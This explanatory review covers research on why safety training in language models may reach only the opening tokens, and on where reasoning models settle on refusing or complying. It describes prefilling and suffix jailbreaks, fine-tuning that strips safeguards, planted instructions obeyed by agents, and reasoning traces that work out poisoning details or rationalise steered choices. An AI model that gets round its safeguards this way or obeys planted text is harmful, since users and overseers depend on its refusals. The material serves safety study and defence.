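# Safety failures deep inside long chains of thought in reasoning models

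## The claim that a model's safety rests on its opening tokens

Developers train large language models to decline harmful requests while still answering ordinary ones. Research on chat models, which begin their reply to the user at once, led to the view that this safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. On this view, a reply that opens with a refusal stays safe, but little prevents any other reply from turning harmful. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) gave this opening-token account its standard form. Findings about the first few words of a chat reply may not carry over to reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before their final answer and so can start safely and fail much later.

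### How a model writes and how it learns to refuse

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt *x*, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the slightly longer text. The probability of a whole response *y* is therefore a product of one-step probabilities:

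$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is everything the model has written before position *t*. The model cannot delete a token after writing it, and each token changes the probabilities of all later tokens. After "I cannot", the model is likely to continue with a refusal.

Developers first train a base model to predict a very large body of text. This model continues text plausibly and will often supply harmful material on request. Developers then train it to refuse such requests, usually in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, including refusals of harmful requests. In preference-based training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes its own answers and a reward signal pushes it towards the kind people prefer. In this literature, an "aligned" model is one that has been through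 such training.

A reasoning model writes a reasoning trace before its answer. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025), a paper on training reasoning models to be safe, describes a typical layout. After the user's prompt, the software places a begin-of-thinking marker right after the formatting that opens the assistant's turn. The model then writes something like "Okay, the user is asking...", ends its thinking with a second marker, and answers. It generates both the trace and the answer one token at a time, and the answer is conditioned on the whole trace.

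Researchers score the outcome by attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful or compliant answer. The name comes from deliberate attacks, but papers on reasoning models also use it for harmful questions asked plainly, with no attempt to trick the model. A judge, usually another language model, decides which answers count as harmful. *ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared several judges and found their verdicts only moderately correlated from one answer to the next, so a gap of a few points between two papers' ASR figures may mean nothing. A model that refuses everything also looks good on ASR. Over-refusal rate (ORR), the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses, reveals this problem. For example, a model is over-refusing if it will not explain how to kill a frozen process on a laptop.

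Other studies use a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to its next-token probabilities) and predicts some property from them, such as whether the model will go on to refuse. A successful probe shows that the activations carry the information, but not that the model's behaviour depends on it. The usual score for a probe or any other detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here, AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a higher refusal score to a random case that ended in refusal than to a random case that did not, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking.

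### The evidence from chat models

Qi and colleagues define shallow safety alignment as training that changes a base model's output distribution mainly over the first few output tokens, just enough to produce a basic refusal. A deeply aligned model could recover even after a harmful start to its response. They tested the base and aligned versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, with GPT-4 as the judge.

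The aligned models' refusals nearly always began the same way. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and the aligned Gemma opened with "I am unable" in 96.7%. These openings could have been just a matter of style, so the researchers tested their effect on the base models, which had no safety training. They wrote the first words of the answer and let the base model continue, a technique known as prefilling. Without prefilling, the Llama-2-7B base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. Prefilling "I apologize" reduced this to 14.4%, and the longer "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced it to 2.1%. The longer phrase reduced the Gemma base model's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%.

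Neither base model's weights had changed. A base model learns from ordinary writing that text that begins as a refusal usually continues as one. Safety training can therefore succeed by the usual measures by making a handful of opening phrases more likely and changing nothing else.

To see whether real aligned models had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared each one with its base version at every position *k* of a harmful answer. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a vocabulary *V* is

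$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(k) = \sum_{v \in V} \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

The divergence measures how differently the two models would continue the same prompt and partial answer. It is zero if their next-token probabilities agree exactly and grows as the aligned model favours tokens to which the base model gives low probability. Suppose only two next tokens were possible, "I" and "Sure". If the aligned model gives them 95% and 5% while the base model gives them 20% and 80%, the divergence is about 1.3 (with natural logarithms). If the aligned model gives them 90% and 10% while the base model gives them 85% and 15%, it is about 0.01.

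The harmful answers for this test came from a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo whose safeguards the researchers had removed. For both Llama and Gemma, the aligned model's predictions diverged from the base model's much more over the first few tokens than later in the answer, where the two were similar. This pattern fits the shortcut well, but some of the later agreement would arise between any two competent language models, since the middle of a set of instructions leaves little choice of next word. The comparison also reflects every difference between a chat model and its base version, including instruction-following, and not just the safety training.

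If safety training changes only the opening of a reply, then a different opening should undo it. Aligned models did become far more likely to produce harmful content when their replies started with a non-refusing opening. Qi and colleagues used this to explain several known attacks. Attackers who search for a string of odd characters to append to a prompt typically want one that makes "Sure, here is" the likely first words. On this view, attackers who resample with unusual settings are waiting for a reply that happens to miss the refusal phrase. In the 2024 paper, Qi and colleagues present these vulnerabilities as related to a shared underlying issue. In the version published at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025, they make the stronger claim that shallow alignment universally contributes to them.

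They also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs. Its attack success rate (ASR) rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six gradient steps, and its output distribution changed most at the first few positions. They then repeated the attack with a penalty that kept the first five tokens close to the original model's distribution and constrained later tokens only weakly. This was nearly enough to stop this kind of attack on a chat model, with a final ASR of 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under standard fine-tuning.

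### Why training would stop at the first few tokens

The explanation that Qi and colleagues offer is about missing data. People who write examples for supervised fine-tuning do not naturally write an answer that gives two steps of a bomb recipe and then refuses. In reinforcement learning the model is scored on its own answers, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening that the reward could penalise. A small piece of algebra shows how little this requires of the model. Split a harmful response *h* into its first token and the rest:

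$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x) \times \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Training can drive the left-hand side to zero by driving the first factor to zero. The second factor can stay at 1, so the model would complete the harmful response with certainty if anything got it past the first token. Neither the training loss nor a normal safety test would show this.

In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (AAAI 2026), Bach, Nguyen and colleagues argue that the cause lies in the training procedure. The training loss is a sum over token positions, and they argue that early positions receive stronger gradients (the signals that determine how each weight changes) because early predictions depend on a shorter context and every later prediction depends on them. The training signal therefore weakens along the response, and later positions keep many of the base model's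 preferences. On Llama 3.1 8B, they measured a KL divergence that fell from about 1.8 at the start of a response to a harmful prompt to about 0.5 within the first twenty tokens.

They also count "base-favored" tokens, which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does. Harmful contexts had about 45 of these at the earliest positions and 35 from position 15 onwards, while benign contexts had about 30 and 25. Most were punctuation and formatting, not dangerous words. The count compares a Llama 3.1 base model with an instruction-tuned Llama 3, so part of the difference may reflect two separate releases. Penalising base-favored tokens during generation cut the success rate of a four-token prefill attack from 47.5% to 0.2%.

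That result is good evidence that the attack relies on the aligned model's resemblance to its base version, but weaker evidence about what causes the resemblance. When Qi and colleagues added training examples in which a refusal follows a harmful start, divergence from the base model at later positions rose markedly, with the same architecture and kind of loss. If fading gradients were the main obstacle, new data alone should not have helped so much.

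The two explanations may be closer than they look. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives the shallow pattern as a theorem from what it calls autoregressive consistency, roughly a model's tendency to continue a text the way it began. Training changes a model only where its predictions are wrong. After "I apologize, but I cannot", a base model already predicts the rest of a refusal fairly well, so it learns little from an example refusal beyond the opening. On this reading, the late gradients are small because of what the examples contain. The theorem extends the argument over repeated training steps. If an update leaves the model's predictions at late positions close to the base model's, the next update will be just as weak there. The paper therefore suggests breaking the consistency at late positions.

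### Four claims

"Safety rests on the opening tokens" runs together several things that research on chat models gave little reason to separate:

- The training claim: safety training changes mainly the early tokens. The KL curve is the evidence for it.
- The decision claim: the early tokens settle whether the model refuses or complies. This rests on the prefilling experiments, where a few words swung the outcome either way.
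- The recovery claim: a model that has got past a bad start does not find its way back to a refusal.
- The control claim: correcting the start is enough to keep the rest safe. The five-token penalty during fine-tuning is the most direct support.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. Training might change a model's distribution at every position while the outcome still depends on the first sentence. The decision claim would then be true and the training claim false. Similarly, a probe that predicts the outcome early is evidence about the decision claim, but not about whether a monitor could stop reading at that point.

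The recovery claim, which concerns responses that start badly, is also easy to confuse with the control claim, which concerns responses that start well. A chat model's response leaves little room for a good start to go wrong. The sample refusal that Qi and colleagues print is 325 tokens long and only elaborates on its opening sentence. Under the opening-token account, a refusal that later reverses itself is unusual. A long reasoning trace gives the model many more chances to change course, so the control claim matters most there for making the model safe.

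### Which opening?

The first token a chat model writes, with only the prompt to go on, is also the first token of the answer the user receives. In a reasoning model, the whole trace separates these two tokens. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) applies this distinction to refusal. A chat model has to decide whether to refuse at the boundary between prompt and response, while a reasoning model could decide on entering the trace, anywhere inside it, or on passing from the trace to the answer.

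A reasoning trace opens differently from a chat reply. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, sampled responses to harmful prompts from two distilled reasoning models, which are smaller models that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its large model R1. The vast majority of responses began with a word like "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model eventually refused. By contrast, 96% of Llama-2's refusals were recognizable from their first two words. A reader can learn almost nothing about the outcome from the first token of a reasoning trace, though the activations behind that token may contain more information.

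The ambiguity shows in where researchers locate the fault. Yang and colleagues report that an internal refusal signal drops at the first token of thought. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports a sharp drop at the fixed tokens that close the thinking, immediately before the answer begins. Both findings could be cited as evidence that safety fails at the opening, but the drops occur at opposite ends of the trace.

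The KL divergence between the aligned and base models can likewise be measured in two places: at position *k* of the trace *r*, given the prompt and $r_{<k}$, or at position *k* of the answer *a*, given the prompt, the full trace and $a_{<k}$. The second measurement depends heavily on which trace the researcher supplies. If the trace ends by concluding that the request is harmful and the model should decline, even a base model will probably predict a refusal next, and the divergence at the start of the answer will be small. A low value there could mean that safety training had no effect, or that its effect was entirely on the trace.

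### Has anyone measured the training claim on reasoning traces?

No published study appears to compare a reasoning model before and after ordinary safety training at each token position, with the reasoning trace and the answer treated separately. In that sense, the training claim is untested for these models, although four papers from 2026 come close to making this comparison.

The closest study is *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a new method of safety training for reasoning models. The method first fine-tunes the model to assess a request, identify and justify any malicious intent, refuse, and redirect the user. It then applies reinforcement learning that scores the trace as well as the answer. *SAVeR²* repeats the KL measurement at each token position over the model's full response, and reports a divergence that stays high throughout on safety data and very low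 on general data. So safety training can reach far into a reasoning model's output, but this method is designed to do that, and the result does not show how deep more conventional training goes. The divergence is also averaged by position in the whole response. Because traces differ in length, position 600 may fall in the trace of one response and in the answer of another, so the curve cannot show whether the change is greater before or after the end-of-thinking marker.

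In a simpler setting, Ma and colleagues had a Llama and a Qwen model write a brief assessment of the user's intent, then a one-word decision such as "REFUSE", then the reply. They trained the models by reinforcement learning to get the decision right. The trained and untrained models diverged throughout the assessment rather than mainly in the first few tokens. The divergence peaked near the decision and faded once the reply was under way. This suggests that training changes a model where the outcome is decided, and that in chat models this happened to be in the first few tokens. The result is only suggestive for reasoning models, because the assessment is short and follows a template with a set place for the decision, while a free-running trace has no such place.

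*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to suggest the opposite. It compared the base model, Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model, with a copy that had a safety instruction added to its prompt. On 500 harmful prompts, the divergence between the two spiked within the first 10 response tokens and decayed after position 30. This shows the effect of an instruction, not of training. It also may not describe thinking at all, because the tokens with the largest divergence included "Here", "Sure" and "Certainly", which begin answers, whereas the traces that Yang and colleagues sampled mostly began with "Okay".

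Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, measured how far training moves a model from its original behavior. They taught ordinary chat models to reason about safety by fine-tuning them on traces from stronger reasoning models, then computed the KL divergence from the original model. Unsafe responses diverged less than safe ones, which fits the idea that failures occur where the model still behaves as it did before fine-tuning. But they averaged the divergence over each entire prompt and response, so their results cannot distinguish a change in the opening tokens from one spread across the trace.

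The measurement is difficult partly because it requires comparing the reasoning model with a copy from just before its safety training. Yamaguchi and colleagues note that no separate safety training is documented for the distilled DeepSeek models, which many of these studies use. Those models seem to have learned whatever refusals they give along with the teacher model's reasoning, and there is no earlier version that reasons the same way without those refusals.

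## Whether refusal or compliance is settled when thinking begins

The claim that a reasoning model decides early whether to refuse or comply has two versions. In the stronger one, the model decides before it writes any of its trace, and the thinking only carries out that decision. In the weaker one, the first few sentences of the trace settle the outcome and the rest changes little. Two sets of experiments on open-weight models seem to conflict. In one, a probe could predict the outcome from the first thinking token. In the other, the same prompt could lead to refusal or compliance depending on which trace the model wrote.

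### Reading the outcome at the first thinking token

The best evidence for the stronger version comes from a study published in June 2026, which tested four reasoning models with roughly 7 to 20 billion parameters: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers used 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones, all chosen to be difficult. Most of the harmful prompts were jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request, for example as a story, and most of the harmless ones resembled harmful requests on the surface. Qwen3-8B complied with 86.9% of the harmful prompts and refused 6.0% of the harmless ones. GPT-OSS-20B was far more cautious, complying with 26.5% and refusing 44.9%.

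The team trained a probe to predict from the activations at the first thinking token whether the model would eventually refuse. The probe was a logistic regression on 100 numbers that summarised the activations, and the team always scored it on examples that it had not seen in training. Its AUROC ranged from 0.84 to 0.95 across the models. When the team turned its scores into yes-or-no forecasts, balanced accuracy was about 88%. (Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the refusals that the probe called correctly and the compliant answers that it called correctly.)

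The text of the first token, by contrast, predicted almost nothing. This fits Yang and colleagues' observation that most traces open with a word like "Okay" even when the model goes on to refuse. The probe must therefore have been using what the model computed from the prompt.

The probe was probably picking up something closer to the model's own reaction to each prompt than just whether the prompt was harmful. The refusal rates suggest that harmfulness alone is a weak predictor of refusal, with an AUROC of about 0.60 for Qwen3-8B and 0.65 for GPT-OSS-20B.

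The team also measured how far apart the activations for the two outcomes were at each point in the trace, relative to the spread within each outcome. The separation was large at the start, fell and stayed low through the middle, and rose again at the end. They found the same pattern in five further models, including the larger Qwen3-32B and two distilled DeepSeek models. Activations in mid-trace also represent whatever the model is writing about, which could easily hide a stable signal about refusal, so the low separation there doesn't show that the model has become undecided.

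### How much the later thinking changes

A second experiment tested whether the thinking that follows can still alter the outcome. The team held the first part of a trace fixed and sampled several continuations from it. If *q* is the share of continuations that end in compliance, the continuation variance is

$$4q(1-q)$$

The variance is 0 if every continuation ends the same way and reaches its maximum of 1 if they split evenly. If seven of eight continuations comply, *q* is 7/8 and the variance is 0.44.

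Small samples make a model look more decided than it is. If refusal and compliance are equally likely after a prefix, the true variance is 1, but the value measured from eight continuations averages 0.875, because eight continuations rarely split exactly in half. If a model complies 95% of the time after a prefix, all eight continuations will comply about two times in three, giving a measured variance of zero. The team found that continuation variance was very low, and that the outcome rarely changed after about the first 20% of the thinking. The bias is too small to explain that result, although it could hide an occasional reversal.

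What a low variance means depends on what the model does after the cut. If it resumes thinking, agreement among the continuations means that the prefix has largely fixed the eventual outcome. If it has to answer at once, agreement means only that the model has settled on an answer at that point, which more thinking might have changed. The team describe the samples as continuations of a fixed prefix, which most naturally means that the model went on thinking. If so, their result bears on the eventual outcome.

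In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) cut traces after each sentence and had the model answer immediately. A probe on the activations after 20 sentences could predict whether an answer produced up to 50 sentences later would be safe, so at least some of the signal persists as the trace grows.

The June team also forced immediate answers in a separate test of thinking budgets. For most of the models, compliance with both harmful and harmless prompts tended to rise as the team allowed more of the trace. GPT-OSS-20B instead refused more of both. Making the models think past their natural stopping point changed little. Switching thinking on and off led to a similar conclusion, that thinking did not make the models better overall at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, though Phi-4-Reasoning was a mild exception.

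These results are evidence against the hope that a model will use its trace to reconsider a bad first reaction, but the trace may still affect the outcome. If a model complies more often after thinking than without it, thinking has changed some outcomes, even if the change was predictable. The team trained their probe on outcomes that came after thinking, so it could have learned to predict the result of the thinking.

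### Changes of mind in the text

Traces often seem to show a model wavering, and the team tested whether this affects the final response. Three language models labelled each sentence of a trace as leaning towards compliance, leaning towards refusal, or neutral. Wherever the stance switched between compliance and refusal, the team sampled 100 final responses from just before the switch and 100 from just after, and compared the compliance rates.

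Only 15–34% of traces, depending on the model, contained a swing, and 71–92% of the swings had no statistically significant effect on the final response. Roughly three quarters of them came when the sampled responses were already almost all refusals or almost all compliant. A model could therefore write a sentence of doubt about a request that it was almost certain to fulfil.

These percentages may overstate how often wavering has no effect. All three labelling models agreed on only 64.4% of segments, and any neutral sentence mislabelled as a change of stance will show no effect. The test also misses modest effects. With 100 responses on each side, a rise in compliance from 50% to 60% would usually fall short of the standard threshold for significance. And when a change of stance comes after the outcome is settled, earlier thinking may have settled it.

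The remaining swings, which did shift the outcome, still occurred between 9 (GPT-OSS-20B) and 19 (Olmo-3-7B-Think) times per 100 traces. Between 87% and 98% of them pushed the outcome in the direction the text suggested. GPT-OSS-20B swung least often, but a larger share of its swings shifted the outcome than in any of the other three models.

### One prompt, several traces

Yamaguchi and colleagues reasoned that if a model decides before it starts to think, it should reach the same outcome whichever trace it writes. They assembled 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts from five benchmarks, and added 500 more borderline prompts for this test because some models refused most of the original set. For each prompt, they had the model write five separate traces, then sampled five answers from each finished trace.

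A judge model gave each answer a compliance score from 0 (a flat refusal) to 1 (full, specific and convincing compliance). The researchers then compared the standard deviation of scores across all 25 answers to a prompt with the average standard deviation within groups of five answers that shared a trace. If the trace decides the outcome, the second figure should be much smaller.

| Model | Mean compliance score | Spread across all answers to a prompt | Spread among answers sharing a trace |
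|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Fixing the trace removed about half of the spread in the two distilled DeepSeek models and nearly all of it in GPT-OSS-20B. But some of this fall would have appeared even if the trace made no difference, because five answers tend to show less spread than 25. If a model complied at random one time in ten, regardless of its trace, its measured spread would still fall by about 38%. Qwen3-8B's spread fell by about the same amount, so its average is weak evidence that the trace matters.

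The result for GPT-OSS-20B is much stronger. If every answer either complied or refused, sampling alone could not reduce the spread by more than about 59%, but it fell by 93%. The judge was a copy of GPT-OSS-20B, though its scores were similar to GPT-4o-mini's on a random subset. Every model also had some prompts for which the total spread was close to its maximum while the spread within each trace was close to zero. On those prompts, some traces led reliably to refusal and others reliably to compliance. Since the prompt was identical each time, the stronger version of the decision claim is false for those prompts.

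A lack of such variation would not have proved that the outcome was settled when thinking began. Yamaguchi and colleagues point out that a model could decide during the trace and still reach the same conclusion every time. Low continuation variance is ambiguous for the same reason, since it may come from an early commitment or from reasoning that reliably ends in the same place.

### How soon a contested prompt settles

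To find where these traces diverge, Yamaguchi and colleagues took 32 of the high-variance prompts for each of two models, the distilled Llama and GPT-OSS-20B. They cut each trace after every sentence and ran ten completions from each cut. In this experiment the model did resume thinking before it answered, so the results show how settled the outcome was after each sentence.

The distilled Llama model's outcomes varied widely given the prompt alone, but the variation dropped sharply within the first few sentences of thinking, often after just one. The researchers then supplied opening sentences from the model's own traces and ran 15 completions from each. Openings with almost the same meaning led to opposite outcomes. In several cases, the model complied after an opening in which it tried to work out how someone might do the harmful thing, but refused after one in which it observed that someone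 was asking about it. Two such openings for one prompt received average scores of 0.98 and 0.00.

The pattern has exceptions, and some openings left refusal and compliance about equally likely. But the same sentences had broadly similar effects on the distilled Qwen model, which had the same teacher, DeepSeek-R1. Both models may have learned from it to associate certain ways of opening a trace with certain ways of ending it. The researchers did not test DeepSeek-R1.

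For distilled models, the weaker version of the decision claim looks right. The first few sentences of the trace settle most of these contested cases, and they usually fall well within the first 20% of the thinking. The two teams nearly agree on this. The outcome depended on which opening sentence the model happened to sample, so the prompt didn't settle it, and no measurement taken before that sentence could have revealed it.

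GPT-OSS-20B settled more gradually, with outcomes becoming more consistent over the trace. Sudden decisions at different points in different traces can also produce a gradual average. Yamaguchi and colleagues show individual traces that change gradually too, which counts against this explanation, but they show only three prompts per model. They also measure position as a fraction of the trace, and their sample GPT-OSS-20B refusal reaches its verdict in fewer than ten sentences, so a gradual change may still take only a few sentences.

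Developers trained GPT-OSS-20B to reason about a written safety policy in its trace, a method known as deliberative alignment. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distillation, by contrast, may teach a model the form of deliberation without its full function. If so, results from distilled models may be a poor guide to models with explicit safety training. But GPT-OSS-20B is also larger and has a different design, so comparing it with a distilled model cannot isolate the effect of training.

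### Why the probe can succeed when the trace still matters

Before a model samples its first thinking token, its activations depend only on the prompt. If that token is nearly always "Okay", the activations at that token will also be nearly the same in every run. A probe at this position must therefore give almost the same score to five traces that start from the same prompt, even if two end in refusal and three in compliance. Its AUROC measures how well it ranks prompts, and provides very little evidence about whether it can distinguish refusal from compliance across runs of one prompt.

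Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, put this in exact terms. Take every pair made up of one run that complied and one that did not, and let κ be the share of pairs in which both runs began from the same starting state. Then

$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{pooled}} = \kappa\,\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\kappa)\,\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{between}}$$

A predictor that uses only the starting state scores exactly 0.5 on the within-state pairs, because it gives both runs the same score. But in a dataset with thousands of prompts, almost all pairs contain runs from different prompts, so κ is tiny and the within-state pairs barely affect the total.

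A probe can score highly even when the thinking decides many of the outcomes. For example, a model might always refuse 30 of 100 prompts, always answer another 30, and decide the other 40 during its thinking, with even odds of either outcome. A probe that sorted these prompts perfectly into the three groups would have an AUROC of 0.92, well within the range that the June team reported. The team's resampling found low continuation variance, which suggests that outcomes for real prompts are much less uncertain than in this example, at least once the trace is under way. The probe could not have shown this.

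An average over continuations can mislead in a similar way. A mean variance of 0.1 could arise because every prompt has about a 2.6% chance of going the other way, or because one prompt in ten is a coin toss and the others never vary. These are very different situations for someone trying to make a model safer. Yamaguchi and colleagues looked for the minority of prompts that could go either way, while the June team described the whole set, and both descriptions can be accurate.

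Jia and colleagues measured the size of this minority contribution directly, though for a different kind of decision. They studied agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling software tools, and planted a hostile instruction in the material that an agent read. They replayed each task exactly up to the moment at which the agent read the instruction, and then reran the rest several times. Let *p(s)* be the share of reruns from state *s* in which the agent obeys the instruction, and ȳ the overall share. The part of the outcome already fixed at the moment of reading is

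$$V = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_s[p(s)]}{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}$$

This equals 1 if each state always leads to the same outcome, and 0 if all states carry the same risk. Unlike the standard deviations above, the estimate includes a correction for the small number of reruns.

Across four sets of tasks, *V* for Qwen3-8B was 0.91 with thinking off and 0.62 with thinking on. In the banking tasks, the first 30% of the reasoning fixed 36% of the variation that was still open when thinking began, the first half fixed 55%, and the first 70% fixed 62%. If those proportions held for the other tasks, about 76% of the total variation would be fixed at the 30% mark and about 86% at the 70% mark. Qwen3-8B is also one of the models whose refusals the June team found so predictable, so how settled a decision is when thinking begins can depend on the kind of decision, even within one model.

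Thinking did not reliably make the models safer. It made Qwen3-8B less likely to obey the planted instruction, but made Llama-3.1-Nemotron and Gemini 2.5 Flash more likely to obey it.

### Easy questions and hard ones

Research on ordinary question answering offers another way to reconcile the results. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained probes to predict a model's final yes-or-no answer from the last token before it began to reason. They tested five small chat models, which reasoned step by step because they were prompted to. The probes' AUROC was at least 0.988 on tasks where the models had to spot an anachronism or judge whether a social interaction was acceptable. It ranged from 0.81 to 0.96 on judging whether a statement about sports was plausible, and from 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction.

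The probes did worst where reasoning was generally most useful. Writing out its reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on logical deduction from 65.4% to 89.6%, but did not improve its accuracy on the social questions. A model that needs several steps to work out an answer can't have the answer ready at the start. Gemma 2 2B is an exception, because it gained nothing from reasoning on logical deduction and still had the lowest AUROC of all, at 0.69. A low AUROC may therefore also mean that the model never understands the question well.

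Much larger reasoning models show a similar split. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS-120B. On easy questions that mostly tested recall, probes could read the final answer long before it was apparent from the text. On hard graduate-level science questions, the researchers found signs of genuine reasoning. Stopping the reasoning as soon as a probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on the easy questions but at most 30% on the hard ones, with similar accuracy.

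Even when a model commits partway through its reasoning, it can do so abruptly. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reports that in most traces on mathematics, science and logic problems, a single sentence took the model from having no preferred answer to its final one. That sentence usually came well before the end of the trace, but its position varied greatly between model families.

Requests for help may divide in the same way. A model can judge an obviously dangerous request as quickly as it recalls a fact, but it may need to reason about a request whose harm depends on who is asking and why. This would explain why most prompts produce the same outcome every time and a minority do not. It doesn't fully explain the June results, because that team chose difficult prompts. But a model may easily reach a verdict on a prompt that is hard to judge correctly. A good disguise could make a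 harmful request look harmless from the first token, giving the model no reason to deliberate. Qwen3-8B complied with 86.9% of the harmful prompts, which looks more like confident error than hesitation.

### Whether the early signal causes the outcome

A probe can succeed because the model's early state causes the final answer, or because both follow from the same features of the prompt. Researchers try to separate these possibilities by steering, which means adding the probe's direction to the activations and seeing whether the answer changes. Cox and colleagues found that this flipped answers more often than equally large changes in unrelated directions. After a flip, the models' output sometimes included invented facts that supported the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) similarly steered reasoning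 models that were deciding whether to call a tool. Steering flipped the decision in between 7% and 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the trace often rationalised the new choice.

Yamaguchi and colleagues ran the corresponding test for refusal. When they removed from the activations a direction that distinguishes refusals from compliant responses, harmful compliance rose in all four models. The effect was less reliable than in chat models, and the models also got worse at harmless reasoning tasks, typically losing 5–30% of their original scores.

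These experiments show that the directions probes find influence behaviour, but they are weaker evidence of when the outcome is settled. Cox and colleagues applied their change at every token after the prompt, and Yamaguchi and colleagues removed the refusal direction throughout generation, so the effect could have arisen at any point in the reasoning. To show that the state at the first token determines whether the model refuses, an experiment would have to change only that state. Yang and colleagues came closer by forcing a different first token or altering the activations behind it, which lowered the rate of harmful answers.

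A model can abandon an answer it had settled on before reasoning if later text contradicts it. Cox and colleagues replaced the models' reasoning with a misleading version that pointed to the wrong answer. This changed more than half of every model's answers on the anachronism questions, even though probes had predicted the original answers almost perfectly before the reasoning began. A reasoning model conditions on its own trace in the same way, so if it writes a bad argument for complying, it may comply even when it had correctly judged at the start that it should refuse.

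How often this happens in the largest models is unknown. The refusal experiments used open-weight models with at most about 32 billion parameters, and nobody appears to have published the same resampling tests on refusals by leading proprietary models. The refusal results also don't cover deception or other harmful behaviour, which may begin only after a model has accepted a task.

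## What counts as a safety failure inside a trace, and where it starts

Experiments on when a reasoning model decides whether to comply usually score only its final answer. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026), the June study whose probe predicted the outcome from the first thinking token, labelled answers as refusals or compliance but did not label the traces. Researchers can use answer labels to study when the outcome is settled, but not when the model first writes something harmful. A model may be certain to comply from its first sentence and still spend a page restating the request before writing anything harmful, or it may write out dangerous details and then refuse.

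### Defining onset

A trace about a harmful request nearly always contains alarming words, so a definition has to look at what each sentence does. Suppose a user asks for the script of a phone scam. A sentence in the trace might do any of these:

- Mention a harm: "Impersonating a tax officer is a crime."
- Weigh whether to help: "Would it be right to write this?"
- Justify helping: "The user is probably training bank staff, so this is fine."
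- Supply harmful content, or plan it: a line of the script, or a list of the threats that the caller will make.

Onset is the position of the first sentence that supplies or plans harm. For a trace *r* made up of sentences $s_1, \dots, s_n$,

$$\text{onset}(r) = \min\{\, i : s_i \text{ supplies or plans harm} \,\}$$

The onset of a safety failure is the first sentence in the trace that supplies or plans harm. A sentence supplies harm if it gives information or text that would help someone carry out the harmful task. It plans harm if it sets out a specific part of that task, such as a step, a tool or a target. "Let me take this step by step" does not count, because it could also appear in a trace about a harmless task. If no sentence supplies or plans harm, the trace has no onset, even if the answer is harmful.

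Justifying help does not count either, because a model can make an excuse for the user and still refuse, though the justification may be where the reasoning goes wrong. *When Safety Fails Before the Answer* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a response from Gemma-2-9B, a chat model asked for a guide to trapping wild birds. The response begins by saying the user has educational purposes, then declines and gives no trapping instructions.

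Onset in this sense also differs from what Yang and colleagues call "reasoning onset", which is the first token the model generates and therefore exists in every trace, harmful or not.

### Three hard cases

The first hard case is a warning that could precede either refusal or compliance. Kakkar and colleagues give the example "This activity is illegal and could result in prosecution." They label it risk acknowledgement, a harmless behaviour, if a refusal follows, and performative safety, a harmful one, if harmful compliance follows. The label depends on what the model writes next, so a monitor reading along could not assign it. Onset avoids this problem because the warning only mentions a harm, so it is not the onset in either trace.

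In other traces, the model works out harmful details and then refuses. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) call this a leak in *Chain of Risk*. In one of their examples, they asked GLM-Z1-9B for the best way to poison someone's food. In its trace, the model considered dosage, how to hide the taste and how to avoid detection before deciding to refuse, and its answer directed the user to emergency services. This trace has an onset even though the answer is safe. How much that matters depends on who can read the trace. Li and colleagues emphasize traces that are shown to users, stored in logs or passed to other tools.

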